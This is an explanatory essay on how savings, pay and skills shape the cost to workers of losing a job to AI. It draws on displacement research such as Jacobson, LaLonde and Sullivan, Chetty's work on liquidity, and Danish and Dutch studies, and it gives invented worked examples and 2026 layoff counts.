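# Adaptive capacity of displaced workers: how savings, income and transferable skills shape the cost of losing a job to AI

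## What is adaptive capacity, and what does a displaced worker lose?

Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to move to new work after displacement without a large loss of welfare. Displacement is involuntary job loss that occurs because the employer closes or moves, runs short of work, or abolishes the position. It excludes quitting and dismissal for misconduct. Some displaced workers find a comparable job within weeks, others take a pay cut that they never make up, and some stop working for good. Savings, skills, age and the local supply of jobs all seem to affect which of these happens. Economists had studied each of these factors for decades before the research was applied to AI.

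Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored the adaptive capacity of American occupations using workers' savings, age, local job density and skill transferability. They did so because earlier research on AI and work had focused mostly on which jobs AI might change, and much less on how workers would fare if they lost those jobs.

### Exposed tasks and lost jobs

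Arguments about AI and employment often conflate whether AI can do a job's tasks, whether the job will disappear, and what the worker would lose if it did. One does not necessarily follow from another. A job can survive even if AI can do most of its tasks, and a worker who loses a job can be earning as much as before within a year.

AI exposure concerns only the tasks. It is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or greatly speed up. To score it, researchers usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and judge the tasks one at a time. Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known rubric in 2024. They asked whether a large language model of the GPT-4 class could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, which amounts to doubling the worker's productivity on it. A task gets the label E1 if the model alone would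 be enough, and E2 if it would also take added software, for instance a program that lets the model search a company's records. In their summary for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, used the version that gives E2 tasks half weight:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{share of tasks in E1} + 0.5 \times \text{share of tasks in E2}$$

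A hypothetical occupation has 20 tasks, of which 8 are E1, 6 are E2 and 6 are neither. Its exposure is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55.

The score is a judgment about technical capability at one date, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the absolute levels are probably too low now. The score still tracks use fairly well. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's predicted exposure and its workers' use of AI. But exposure measures disagree with one another, and several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on current use, according to a Brookings review of recent research.

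Even heavy use of AI in a job does not show whether the job will disappear. Suppose AI halves the time a bookkeeper spends matching invoices to payments. The firm may cut bookkeepers because it needs fewer hours for the same accounts (which economists call the displacement effect). It may also lower its prices, win more clients and keep everyone (the scale effect). Or the bookkeepers may take on new tasks, such as checking the software's output (the reinstatement effect). The number of jobs that remain depends on the relative size of these effects, which task lists do not measure. Manning and Aguirre therefore treat exposure as, at best, often necessary for displacement by AI, but never sufficient.

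### What the loss consists of

A displaced worker loses pay while looking for a job, and unemployment insurance replaces only some of it for those who qualify. This is the most visible cost, but usually not the largest for long-serving workers.

The next job often pays less. Firms pay long-serving employees partly for knowing their customers, systems and products, and another employer has little reason to pay for that knowledge. The old job may also have been an unusually good match or paid a union premium. Some firms underpay people early in their careers and make up the difference later, so a worker who loses the job in mid-career misses the higher pay. Pay in the new job may then grow more slowly than it would have in the old one.

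New jobs are also less secure, and a first displacement can lead to a second. Ann Stevens's 1997 paper on the persistence of displacement losses is subtitled "The Importance of Multiple Job Losses". More recently, Figueiredo and colleagues, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that displacement lowers the probability of permanent employment by 19% within a year and by 12% after five years. Some people leave the labour force and lose all the pay they would have earned until retirement.

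Economists speak of scarring when an earnings loss, or a raised risk of unemployment, lasts for years after displacement.

### How economists measure the earnings loss

To measure how much pay a worker loses after a layoff, economists compare what the worker earns with what they would have earned had the layoff never happened. Comparing pay before and after the layoff gives the wrong answer because pay would have changed anyway. Nobody can observe what the worker would have earned, so economists estimate it from similar workers who kept their jobs. The classic study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. Their companion article, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), explains the method with worked figures.

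They used Pennsylvania employers' unemployment insurance tax records, which gave quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of the state's workers and the size of each worker's firm. The records did not show why workers had left their jobs. To screen out people who had quit or been fired for cause, the researchers kept only those who left firms whose employment had fallen at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same employer for at least six years by the start of 1980. The comparison group consisted of workers who stayed with one employer through 1986.

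The average annual earnings of workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 show how the calculation goes, in 1987 dollars:

| | Displaced | Kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | −$2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | −$8,008 |
| Change | −$2,108 | +$3,095 | −$5,203 |

(Some figures in the change row are off by a dollar because of rounding.) The displaced workers had always earned somewhat less than other workers, so the layoff cost them only the growth in that gap, which was $5,203 in 1986. Comparing their own earnings before and after the layoff would have put the loss at $2,108, because it leaves out the raises that other workers had received in the meantime.

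The calculation assumes that the gap would have stayed constant without the layoffs, which is reasonable because the gap had been fairly steady through the 1970s. It began to widen a year or two before the layoffs, as struggling firms cut overtime or sent people home temporarily, so the base period has to end well before the layoffs.

For the main estimates, the authors pooled everyone who lost a job between 1980 and 1986 and fitted an equation:

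$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + x_{it}\beta + \sum_{k \ge -20} \delta_k D^k_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*y* is the earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t*. α is a fixed level of pay for each worker, which controls for permanent differences between workers, and γ controls for changes in pay common to all workers in that quarter. *x* includes age and sex. *D* equals 1 if the worker lost the job *k* quarters earlier, with negative values of *k* for quarters before the loss, and ε is the error. The coefficients of interest are the δs, each of which is the average effect of displacement on earnings *k* quarters after it.

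In the first year after separation, workers earned $9,676 less than expected, about 40% of their 1979 earnings. In the fifth year they still earned $6,575 less, or 27%. Earnings recovered little after the third year. The estimated present value of the whole loss, if it persisted until age 65, was about $80,000 per worker. Only about $20,000 of that came in the first six quarters, and by the end of that period nearly everyone in the sample had found stable work. Even if unemployment caused all of that early loss, it would account for only about a quarter of the total.

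These estimates could be biased in either direction. Firms might have let go of their weakest workers, whose pay would have fallen anyway. Limiting the sample to firms in steep decline makes that less likely, and the estimated losses grew when Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan allowed each worker an individual earnings trend, as they reported in the 1992 working paper of the same title. The comparison group is a bigger concern. It includes only workers who kept their jobs through 1986, which no one working in 1981 could be sure of doing, so it pushes the estimated losses up. The sample restrictions push them down, because they exclude the roughly 25% of long-serving leavers who had no later earnings in the Pennsylvania records. The records did not show whether these people had moved to another state or stopped working. Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage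 points.

These results may not carry over to other workers. People with this much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally, and three-quarters of those in the Pennsylvania sample came from manufacturing. Fifth-year losses reached 40% of former earnings in primary metals but were 3.5% in finance, insurance and real estate, the group closest to the office work that AI affects most. The 3.5% figure is based on only 183 people, and Jacobson and colleagues suggest that these workers may have done well because their industries were hiring at the time. Displaced office workers would not have that advantage if AI reduced office employment generally.

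Later work suggests that these losses are not just the result of losing well-paid union jobs in steel. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) used data on hours and pay to study people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession. Most of the loss came from hourly wages, which fell at displacement and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss came from losing an employer that paid above the going rate. Wages fell substantially even for the 70% of workers who moved to employers that were at least as generous by this measure.

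### Health and mortality

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to federal death records from 1980 to 2006. As in the earnings study, displaced workers were long-serving employees who left firms with large falls in employment, but this study covered only men. In the year after displacement, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later their yearly risk of dying was still 10% to 15% higher.

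These increases are relative to a risk that is small for men of working age. If, for illustration, 3 in 1,000 of these men would normally die in a given year, a rise of 50% to 100% would mean 4.5 to 6 deaths in 1,000. Over twenty years and hundreds of thousands of workers, that still adds up to many extra deaths, and no estimate of lost earnings includes them.

### An invented example over ten years

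In this invented example, a worker earns $50,000 a year processing insurance claims, in a job where pay rises by $500 a year. Her employer eliminates her job. She spends six months looking for work, then takes a job at $42,000 a year, where pay rises by $300 a year. In the sixth year, the new employer cuts staff, and she is out of work for three months before finding another job at the same pay. The example ignores unemployment benefits, taxes and inflation.

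| Source of the loss | Dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without work | 25,000 | 21% |
| Lower starting pay in the new job | 76,000 | 63% |
| Slower pay growth | 9,000 | 7% |
| Second spell without work | 10,875 | 9% |
| Total over ten years | 120,875 | 100% |

In the old job she would have earned $522,500 over the decade. She earns $401,625 instead, and 79% of the loss comes after she first returns to work, including her second spell without a job. More than two-thirds of the loss builds up while she holds a job and counts as reemployed in official statistics. The $8,000 gap in starting pay accounts for most of the loss because it recurs every year. If she had left the labour force after the first six months, she would have lost the entire $522,500, so even a small share of workers who never return can raise the average loss substantially.

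### Layoffs attributed to AI by late 2026

The most widely quoted US counts of job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find work. It tallies the cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, about 21%, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

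That is about 5,000 a month. For comparison, Jacobson and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 million Americans lost jobs to plant closings and permanent layoffs in 1988, when the economy was smaller and doing well. Hiring was weak in late 2026, with payrolls down by 6,000 in November, but unemployment stood at 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Manning and Aguirre place 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Even if every layoff in the Goldman count had come from that group, only about 0.6% of those workers would have lost their jobs.

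All these counts rely on what employers choose to announce, and there are good reasons to doubt that employers give the real cause of layoffs. Investors ask executives how they are using AI to save money, and the Brookings review notes that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

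The monthly figures are also suspiciously erratic. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's capabilities did not fall and then recover over those months, so the swings must largely reflect the timing of a few big announcements and whatever reasons companies found convenient to give. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A cut attributed to AI does not always mean that software took over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has argued that companies are moving the money for these roles into AI whether or not AI replaces the people in them.

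The Goldman count can also be too low. As Lichtenberg points out, it covers only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out hiring freezes, openings that managers never post, and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly double the pace of the announced layoffs.

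## How do savings change the cost of losing a job?

A worker who loses a job to AI still has to pay for rent and groceries, like any other displaced worker, so older research on savings and job loss should mostly apply. Savings could help a household keep up its spending without the lost wage, which reduces hardship even if the next job is no better. They could also let the worker turn down a poor offer and keep looking, which could shrink the earnings loss itself, but only if waiting brings better offers.

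When someone loses a job, the household needs money it can get at quickly. The usual measure of this is net liquid wealth, which is total wealth minus equity in homes, businesses and vehicles and unsecured debt such as credit card balances. A household faces a liquidity constraint if it cannot draw on savings or borrow enough to keep up its spending while someone is out of work.

### Keeping up spending

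The most complete evidence comes from Denmark. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, linked records from the country's largest bank to government data on pay, taxes and mortgages. They followed 10,002 people who lost jobs between 2010 and 2015, from 18 months before the loss to 24 months after. Because they could see nearly all the money entering and leaving these households' accounts, they could compare the total of the responses they measured with the lost income, and the two matched to within 1%.

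The lost wages amounted to about seven months of the household's former disposable income. Government transfers replaced two-thirds of that and left a loss of about 2.4 months' income, which households covered like this:

| Response | Share of the remaining income loss |
|---|---|
| Saving less, or drawing down liquid assets | 49% |
| Spending less | 30% |
| Private transfers and other income | 10% |
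| Higher earnings by a partner | 7% |
| Borrowing more, or repaying less debt | under 5% |

Liquid assets covered half of the income that households lost. They provided more than two-thirds of households' self-insurance, which includes every way of covering the loss except cutting spending. Manning and Aguirre mistakenly cite the first figure as half of self-insurance.

Many households had been putting money aside before the layoff and stopped afterward, so they did not need a large stock of savings for all of this. A family that saves $300 a month can lose $300 of monthly income without drawing on its savings or cutting its spending.

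The averages combine households that responded very differently. Andersen and colleagues split the sample by whether a household held liquid assets worth at least two months' income about two years earlier. Households with less than that cut their spending by 41% of the lost income, and the others by 11%, even though the second group lost somewhat more income. The standard errors are 12 and 10 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 30 points. People who save may differ from people who don't in ways that help them after a layoff. Still, the households with savings covered most of their loss from those savings, which is hard to explain if the money itself made no difference.

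Total spending fell by 6% at the time of the job loss and then stayed 4% to 5% below its old level. Households kept paying their utility bills but cut back sharply on restaurants and bars. Grocery spending fell by about as much as total spending, so these families cut back on necessities as well as luxuries.

A lump sum paid at layoff can support a worker's spending as savings do, if it lasts. Danish workers who received severance pay spent more just before they left, but stayed closer to their old spending for the next two years. Brazilian workers spent theirs more quickly, and Gerard and Naritomi (2021) argue in *Job Displacement Insurance and the Lack of Consumption Smoothing* that severance pay can lose much of its value as insurance when people spend it soon after it arrives.

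American households probably have to cover more of a long spell of unemployment themselves than Danish households do, because unemployment insurance is typically limited to six months in the United States but lasts up to two years in Denmark. American job losers have also tended to have very little money at hand. *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Chetty, 2008) used Census Bureau survey data from 1985 to 2000, in which the median man claiming benefits had net liquid wealth of $128 in 1990 dollars. Nearly half of job losers had no liquid wealth. These figures are too old to be a good guide to the exact amounts today.

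### Why people with cash search for longer

Economists have known since the 1980s that higher unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment. In the United States, a 10% rise in benefits makes the average spell 4% to 8% longer. The traditional explanation was moral hazard, meaning that benefits reduce the gain from taking a job, so people search less for one.

Chetty pointed out that this explanation fits only people who can pay their bills without the benefits. Someone with no savings has to take almost any job, however unsuitable. Benefits let them search for about as long as they would have with savings or a loan. In that case, the longer search makes the worker better off and doesn't show that benefits distorted their incentive to work.

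The argument rests on a model in which an unemployed worker chooses how much effort *s* to put into searching. Effort has a cost ψ(*s*), which climbs more and more steeply. The worker adds effort until the last bit costs as much as it gains:

$$\psi'(s) = V(A) - U(A)$$

*V* is the value of having found a job, *U* is the value of still being unemployed, and both depend on the worker's savings *A*. Now suppose that the worker gets one more dollar, either as a benefit *b*, as savings or as a wage *w*. The response depends on how much an extra dollar of spending is worth to the worker. Chetty writes this as *u′* for someone out of work and *v′* for someone in work:

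$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = \frac{-u'}{\psi''(s)}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A} = \frac{v' - u'}{\psi''(s)}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial w} = \frac{v'}{\psi''(s)}$$

Subtracting the third expression from the second gives the first:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial s}{\partial A}}_{\text{liquidity}} - \underbrace{\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}}_{\text{moral hazard}}$$

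A dollar that only the unemployed receive has the same effect as a dollar of unconditional cash plus a one-dollar wage cut. The cash relieves the shortage of money (the liquidity effect), and the wage cut weakens the incentive to work (the incentive effect). For a worker with ample savings, an extra dollar is worth about the same in or out of work, so *v′* and *u′* nearly cancel and only the incentive effect remains. For a worker who is skipping meals to pay the rent, *u′* is far larger than *v′*, and the liquidity effect can be larger than the incentive effect.

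Chetty first tested this with data on assets. He studied 4,560 spells of unemployment among working-age men who claimed benefits, about half of which had data on wealth before the job loss, and compared states and years with high and low benefits. In the quarter of men with the least net liquid wealth, 68% were still unemployed after 15 weeks where benefits were high, compared with 55% where they were low. In the next quarter, the figures were 70% and 63%. In the wealthier half, benefits made almost no difference. If benefits prolonged unemployment mainly by weakening the incentive to find work, the wealthier men should have stayed unemployed longer too. But this evidence is not conclusive, because people without savings might be more sensitive to incentives.

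Severance pay gets around this problem. A worker keeps it even after finding a job the next morning, so it cannot weaken the incentive to look for one, and any effect on search must come from the cash. Chetty used two surveys covering 2,441 men, of whom 471 had received severance pay. After ten weeks, 75% of the recipients were still out of work, against 68% of the others, after an adjustment for years with the employer. Among men who probably had little wealth, severance pay cut the initial rate of finding a job by nearly half, while among the rest it had little or no effect. (The surveys lacked data on wealth, so Chetty predicted it from age, wage, education and marital status.)

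He then combined the two sets of results. The average severance payment was worth 10.7 weeks' wages, or 21.4 weeks of benefits at half pay. It reduced the initial job-finding rate by about half as much as his estimate for a doubling of benefits. Benefits last for 26 weeks, so the share of their effect that comes from liquidity is roughly

$$0.5 \times \frac{26}{21.4} \approx 0.6$$

This 60% is rough because it mixes two different samples. Firms also do not give severance pay at random. Those that pay it may employ people with specialised skills, who would take longer to find a suitable job even without it.

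Card, Chetty and Weber made a cleaner comparison in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), using records of more than half a million people who lost their jobs in Austria, where eligibility for severance pay had a sharp cut-off. Workers just above and just below the cut-off should be alike in most other ways. Severance pay worth two months' earnings lowered the job-finding rate by 8% to 12%. This effect is smaller than the 18% to 23% Chetty found in American surveys, but there is much less doubt that the money caused it.

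### Two workers with different savings

In this invented example, Dana and Luis process insurance claims at the same firm for $50,000 a year, and both lose their jobs on the same day. Each household can get by on $3,000 a month and receives $1,600 a month in unemployment benefits for six months. Dana has $2,800 in savings and Luis has $17,400.

| | Dana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $2,800 | $17,400 |
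| Needed from savings each month, months 1–6 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Needed from savings each month after that | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Months until the savings run out | 2 | 9 |

Luis has about six times as much money as Dana but can search for only four and a half times as long, because his benefits end after six months. Without benefits, Dana's money would last less than one month and Luis's just under six.

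At the end of the second month, both get an offer of $42,000 a year. Dana has to take it, but Luis can wait, and three months later he finds a job at $46,000. Waiting costs him $10,500 in wages, of which benefits replace $4,800, so he is $5,700 behind Dana when he starts. Ignoring taxes, the extra $4,000 a year makes up for this in about 17 months, after which he is ahead. If no better offer arrives and he takes a $42,000 job after the same three months, he stays $5,700 behind.

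Real workers would not wait until their savings ran out to take a poor offer. Dana might well take one in the first month for fear that nothing else will come. In Chetty's simulations, extra cash had little effect on job search once workers had more than about $10,000 in savings, which was 29 weeks' pay for the worker in the model.

### Why housing wealth is hard to classify

Manning and Aguirre leave home equity out of their wealth measure, so a 60-year-old with a paid-off house and $3,000 in the bank counts the same as a renter with $3,000 in the bank. This is defensible because unemployed people rarely manage to turn a house into cash. Andersen and colleagues found no increase in borrowing against homes after a job loss in the Danish sample, even though 63% of people owned their homes and the mortgage market was well developed. They also cite evidence that many unemployed Americans would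 like to refinance their mortgages but cannot because they are out of work. Selling is slow and disruptive, and Chetty cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of the unemployed sell their home while out of work.

A mortgage can make losing a job worse, because a household cannot cut its mortgage payments the way it can cut restaurant meals. Chetty found that unemployment benefits affected job search more among people with mortgages than among those without, most of whom were renters. The mortgage holders had higher incomes and more wealth, but they seem to have had less cash available. A few Danish owners lowered their payments by switching to interest-only or adjustable-rate loans.

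Whether to count home equity as savings probably depends on how long the loss of earnings lasts. Home equity is of little use in the third month of unemployment, so it makes sense to leave it out when estimating how long someone can search for a job. Leaving it out is harder to justify when estimating how well someone can live on permanently lower pay. An earnings loss can last for a decade or more, which gives an owner time to sell and move somewhere cheaper, and an owner with no mortgage has lower bills from the start.

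### Does a longer search lead to a better job?

Chetty argues that if people with cash choose to search for longer, the extra time benefits them even if their next job is no better, because they can use it to compare offers or recover from the layoff. The earnings loss, however, depends heavily on the quality of the next job. Card and colleagues found that the Austrian severance payments lengthened the search but had little or no effect on the quality of the match between worker and job.

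Studies disagree about whether longer unemployment benefits raise or lower wages in the next job. Manning and Aguirre report that Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised those wages by 0.5%, while Schmieder and colleagues (2016) found that longer benefits lowered them in Germany. Either result is plausible. More time lets people hold out for a better offer, but their skills can deteriorate and employers may be wary of a long gap on a CV. Benefits are also an imperfect stand-in for savings, since workers who take a job lose their benefits but keep any savings they have left.

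The best evidence that having cash improves later employment concerns job security. Figueiredo, Marie and Markiewicz (2023), in *Job Security and Liquid Wealth*, studied 38,925 Dutch men who lost their jobs between 2007 and 2014. Workers whose employers went bankrupt could claim a lump sum from the public employment office, which averaged about €2,600, or one month's pay, while workers laid off by other firms for economic reasons could not. A year later, the probability of holding a permanent job had fallen by 16% for workers eligible for the lump sum and 25% for the others. Among the fifth of workers with the least liquid wealth, it had fallen by 24% and 34%, and the gap was still there after five years. The gap was the same size whether or not these workers had home equity.

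Workers eligible for the money also took about two weeks longer to find work, and five years later their wage losses were 5 percentage points smaller, compared with an average loss of 14%. Job security seems to be part of the reason. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Job Security after Displacement and the Role of Cash-on-Hand* (2026), a summary of the journal version, displaced workers who lost job security had wage losses 21% larger than those who kept a permanent contract.

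These effects are large for one month's pay, and the cash may not have caused all of them. Other employers may suspect that a firm making layoffs got rid of its weaker staff, whereas a bankruptcy puts everyone out of work. Dutch firms had limited choice, though, because they had to dismiss the most recent hires first within each age band and type of job. The lump sum also replaced unpaid salary, overtime and holiday pay. A solvent employer would normally have paid these already, so the two groups' bank balances probably differed by less than €2,600.

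The results for wealthy workers raise further doubts. In the fifth with the most liquid wealth, eligible workers were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be in permanent employment after a year, although the payment was worth only 2% of their liquid wealth. Such a small sum seems unlikely to have changed their search. If the same unexplained difference existed among the poorest fifth, it would account for more than half of their 10-point gap. However, the gap disappeared within five years among the wealthy but not among the poor, as expected if cash matters more to people who are short of it. The payment probably had a real effect, but one smaller than Figueiredo and colleagues' headline figures.

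Savings therefore support a household's spending between jobs much more than they have been shown to improve the worker's next job. In the ten-year example, enough savings would have covered the claims processor's spending during her first six months without work. If they had also raised her later pay by 0.5%, as in the more favourable of the two benefit studies, she would have recovered about $2,000 of the roughly $121,000 she lost.

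## Do higher-paid workers lose more or less?

High pay makes it easier to save, and it often reflects skills that many employers want. But part of a high salary may pay for knowledge that is worth little outside one firm or occupation. Two people earning $90,000 can face very different losses if one has skills that many firms are hiring for and the other has spent twenty years mastering software that only her employer uses.

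Helm, Kuegler and Schoenberg found in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* that low-wage workers also lose a lot of pay by leaving firms that pay everyone well, while high-wage workers tend to end up in jobs that suit them less well.

### Dollars, percentages and welfare

Whether higher-paid workers lose more also depends on the unit used to measure the loss. In this invented example, Ruth, a manager, and Omar, a clerk, both lose their jobs and take new ones at lower pay.

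| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Old pay | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| New pay | $96,000 | $25,500 |
| Loss in dollars | $24,000 | $4,500 |
| Loss in percent | 20% | 15% |
| Welfare loss if a dollar's value falls in proportion to income | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Welfare loss if it falls with the square of income (Ruth = 1) | 1 | 2.8 |

Ruth loses more in dollars and in percent. The welfare comparison depends on how much less a dollar is worth to someone with a higher income. If Ruth values a dollar a quarter as much as Omar does, because she earned four times as much, her loss is still the larger one. If she values it only a sixteenth as much, Omar's loss is nearly three times hers:

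$$\frac{1/25{,}500 - 1/30{,}000}{1/96{,}000 - 1/120{,}000} \approx 2.8$$

Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth. Both calculations also assume that people spend exactly what they earn, so any savings Ruth has would shrink her loss further.

### What earlier technologies did to well-paid workers

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) studied how American workers' earnings changed after firms in their industry patented technology related to the workers' tasks. They had GPT-4 sort the tasks in a government catalogue of job descriptions into routine, meaning someone could write them out as repeatable instructions, and non-routine. About 62% were routine.

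They then selected breakthrough patents, the top 10% on a score that rewards patents for differing from earlier ones and resembling later ones. To match patents with jobs, they turned each patent's text and each occupation's routine and non-routine task descriptions into lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the words. They compared these lists and kept only the closest fifth of the matches. A worker's exposure in a given year is

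$$\xi^{j}_{o,k,t} = \theta^{j}_{o}\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{b}\rho^{j}_{o,b}\Big)$$

Here *j* is the task type, routine or non-routine, and θ is the share of occupation *o*'s tasks of that type. ρ is the similarity between those tasks and patent *b*, from 0 to 1. The sum covers the breakthrough patents issued in year *t* to firms in industry *k*.

Kogan and colleagues call a technology labour-saving if it relates to routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it relates to non-routine ones. For example, a patent for processing transactions in medical savings accounts was labour-saving for insurance claims clerks, while a system for estimating construction costs was labour-augmenting for architects. The same invention can be both, as with a method of copying DNA that was labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

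These labels rest on an assumption about what machines can do, but employment changed in line with them. Labour-saving exposure at the 90th percentile, rather than the median, was associated with a 4.6% fall in an occupation's total pay within an industry over the next decade. The same comparison for labour-augmenting exposure showed a 9.1% rise, almost entirely because employers hired more people.

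The people already in those jobs did not share in that growth. Kogan and colleagues matched survey data on occupations to Social Security earnings records for 1981 to 2016, which let them follow people who changed employer or occupation, and compared workers of similar age and past earnings. The same increase in labour-saving exposure lowered a worker's earnings over the next five years by about 2.1%. Labour-augmenting exposure lowered them by 1.3%, while newcomers to the same jobs earned about 4% more than similar incumbents had earned before, probably because the new technology required skills that newcomers had and many incumbents lacked.

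Because firms might develop technology in response to changes already under way in a job, the researchers also used older breakthroughs in other fields to predict patents. The estimates were similar in size, but the researchers could no longer rule out an average effect of zero for labour-augmenting technology.

The effect of labour-augmenting technology varied widely with how well someone earned compared with others in the same occupation and industry:

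| Pay rank among peers | Effect of labour-saving technology | Effect of labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| 25th to 50th percentile | −1.7% | −0.9% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | −2.3% | −2.0% |
| Top 5% | −2.6% | −4.6% |

Labour-saving technology cost workers about the same whatever their pay rank, but labour-augmenting technology cost the top 5% of earners about five times as much as the bottom half. Commenting on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's study, Papanikolaou (*Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, 2025) suggests that the best-paid people in a job earn more partly because they have occupation-specific skills that do not transfer easily. The pattern held when the researchers ranked people by two years' earnings or adjusted for their employer's average pay,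 which makes one lucky year or a generous employer less likely explanations for it.

These averages combine many small changes with a few very large losses. Kogan and colleagues counted people as having lost a job if they left their employer within five years and their earnings growth was in the bottom fifth. About 18% of workers met this definition, and their earnings fell by roughly 60%. Labour-saving exposure raised the chance of such a loss by 1.1 percentage points, enough to explain about half of the average fall in earnings. For the top 5%, labour-augmenting exposure raised it by 3.8 points, which explains almost three-quarters of their fall in earnings. The definition also includes people who chose to move to an easier job.

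The ranking compares workers with their peers, so an unusually well-paid secretary is near the top and a poorly paid surgeon near the bottom. These findings therefore don't show that well-paid occupations lose more than badly paid ones. The estimates also leave out wider benefits. In industries with more innovation, workers' earnings generally rose, after accounting for the direct effect on each person's tasks.

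Applying the results to AI is harder still, because the method assumes that machines cannot do non-routine tasks by themselves. That was reasonable for most of the period up to 2016, but AI models now write software and draft legal documents. If AI mostly replaces people in such work, the labour-saving results are the better guide, and the best-paid people in a job have no special reason to worry. But they have the most to lose if AI mostly changes the skills that the job requires.

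### Why studies of education disagree

Education is a common stand-in for earning power, and the evidence on it conflicts. Braga (2018), in *Earnings dynamics*, found that more educated workers suffer larger wage losses after displacement. Manning and Aguirre give his figures as 20% for people with a bachelor's degree and 3% for high school dropouts. Even under the steeper of the two welfare assumptions above, the graduate would lose more welfare than the dropout, unless the graduate had earned more than eight times as much.

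Manning and Aguirre attribute the difference to lost investments in firm-specific training. Braga attributes it to reputation, and argues that employers cannot see ability directly, so they treat a degree as a good sign and a layoff as a bad one. In his model, schooling raises productivity more for able people, so a graduate has more to lose when a layoff makes employers doubt their ability.

His earlier work on unemployment, *Three Essays in Labor and Education Economics* (Braga, 2014), fits this account. Among the non-black men he studied, a year of unemployment reduced the wage gain from each year of schooling by about 2 percentage points. By that estimate, a year of unemployment would lower wages by about 8 percentage points more for someone with a four-year degree than for someone who stopped at high school. Accounting for years with the current employer barely changed the result, which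 counts against firm-specific training as the main cause.

Two other studies also suggest that higher-paid workers lose more. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) reports the largest effects among older, male and college-educated workers, and among those who would otherwise have earned the most. This may be partly because these workers had more pay to lose. *The Costs of Displacement in Brazil* finds that long-serving workers lost about 20% of their monthly wages in the long term, and that educated workers from big firms accounted for much of this result.

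In Sweden, by contrast, more educated workers had smaller earnings losses after their workplaces closed, according to Manning and Aguirre's account of *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey and colleagues, 2023). Annual earnings for the displaced workers in that study fell by 24% at first, and about a third of the loss remained after ten years.

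The findings may conflict partly because Braga reports wage losses, which affect people only while they are working, whereas annual earnings also fall when someone is out of work. For example, if a graduate's wage drops by 20% and she is out of work for 5% of the year, her annual earnings fall by 24%. If a dropout's wage drops by only 3% but he is out of work for 30% of the year, his annual earnings fall by 32%. The difference between wages and earnings probably matters a good deal in the Swedish case, where employment fell by 15 percentage points.

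How people lost their jobs also differs. Employers have little reason to doubt people who lost their jobs because a whole workplace closed, as in the Dutch bankruptcies. Braga's explanation applies best when an employer chooses whom to dismiss. Similarly, a graduate who loses a job to AI may face fewer doubts from employers if the firm shut an entire department than if it chose them from a team.

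National pay systems may explain some of the rest. Fernandez-Guerrico and Tojerow (2026) studied wage bargaining in Belgium and found evidence that narrower pay differences help displaced workers find work sooner and limit their moves to lower-paying firms, mainly among high-skill service workers. Sweden also sets much of its pay through coordinated bargaining, so educated Swedes may have less to lose than educated Americans.

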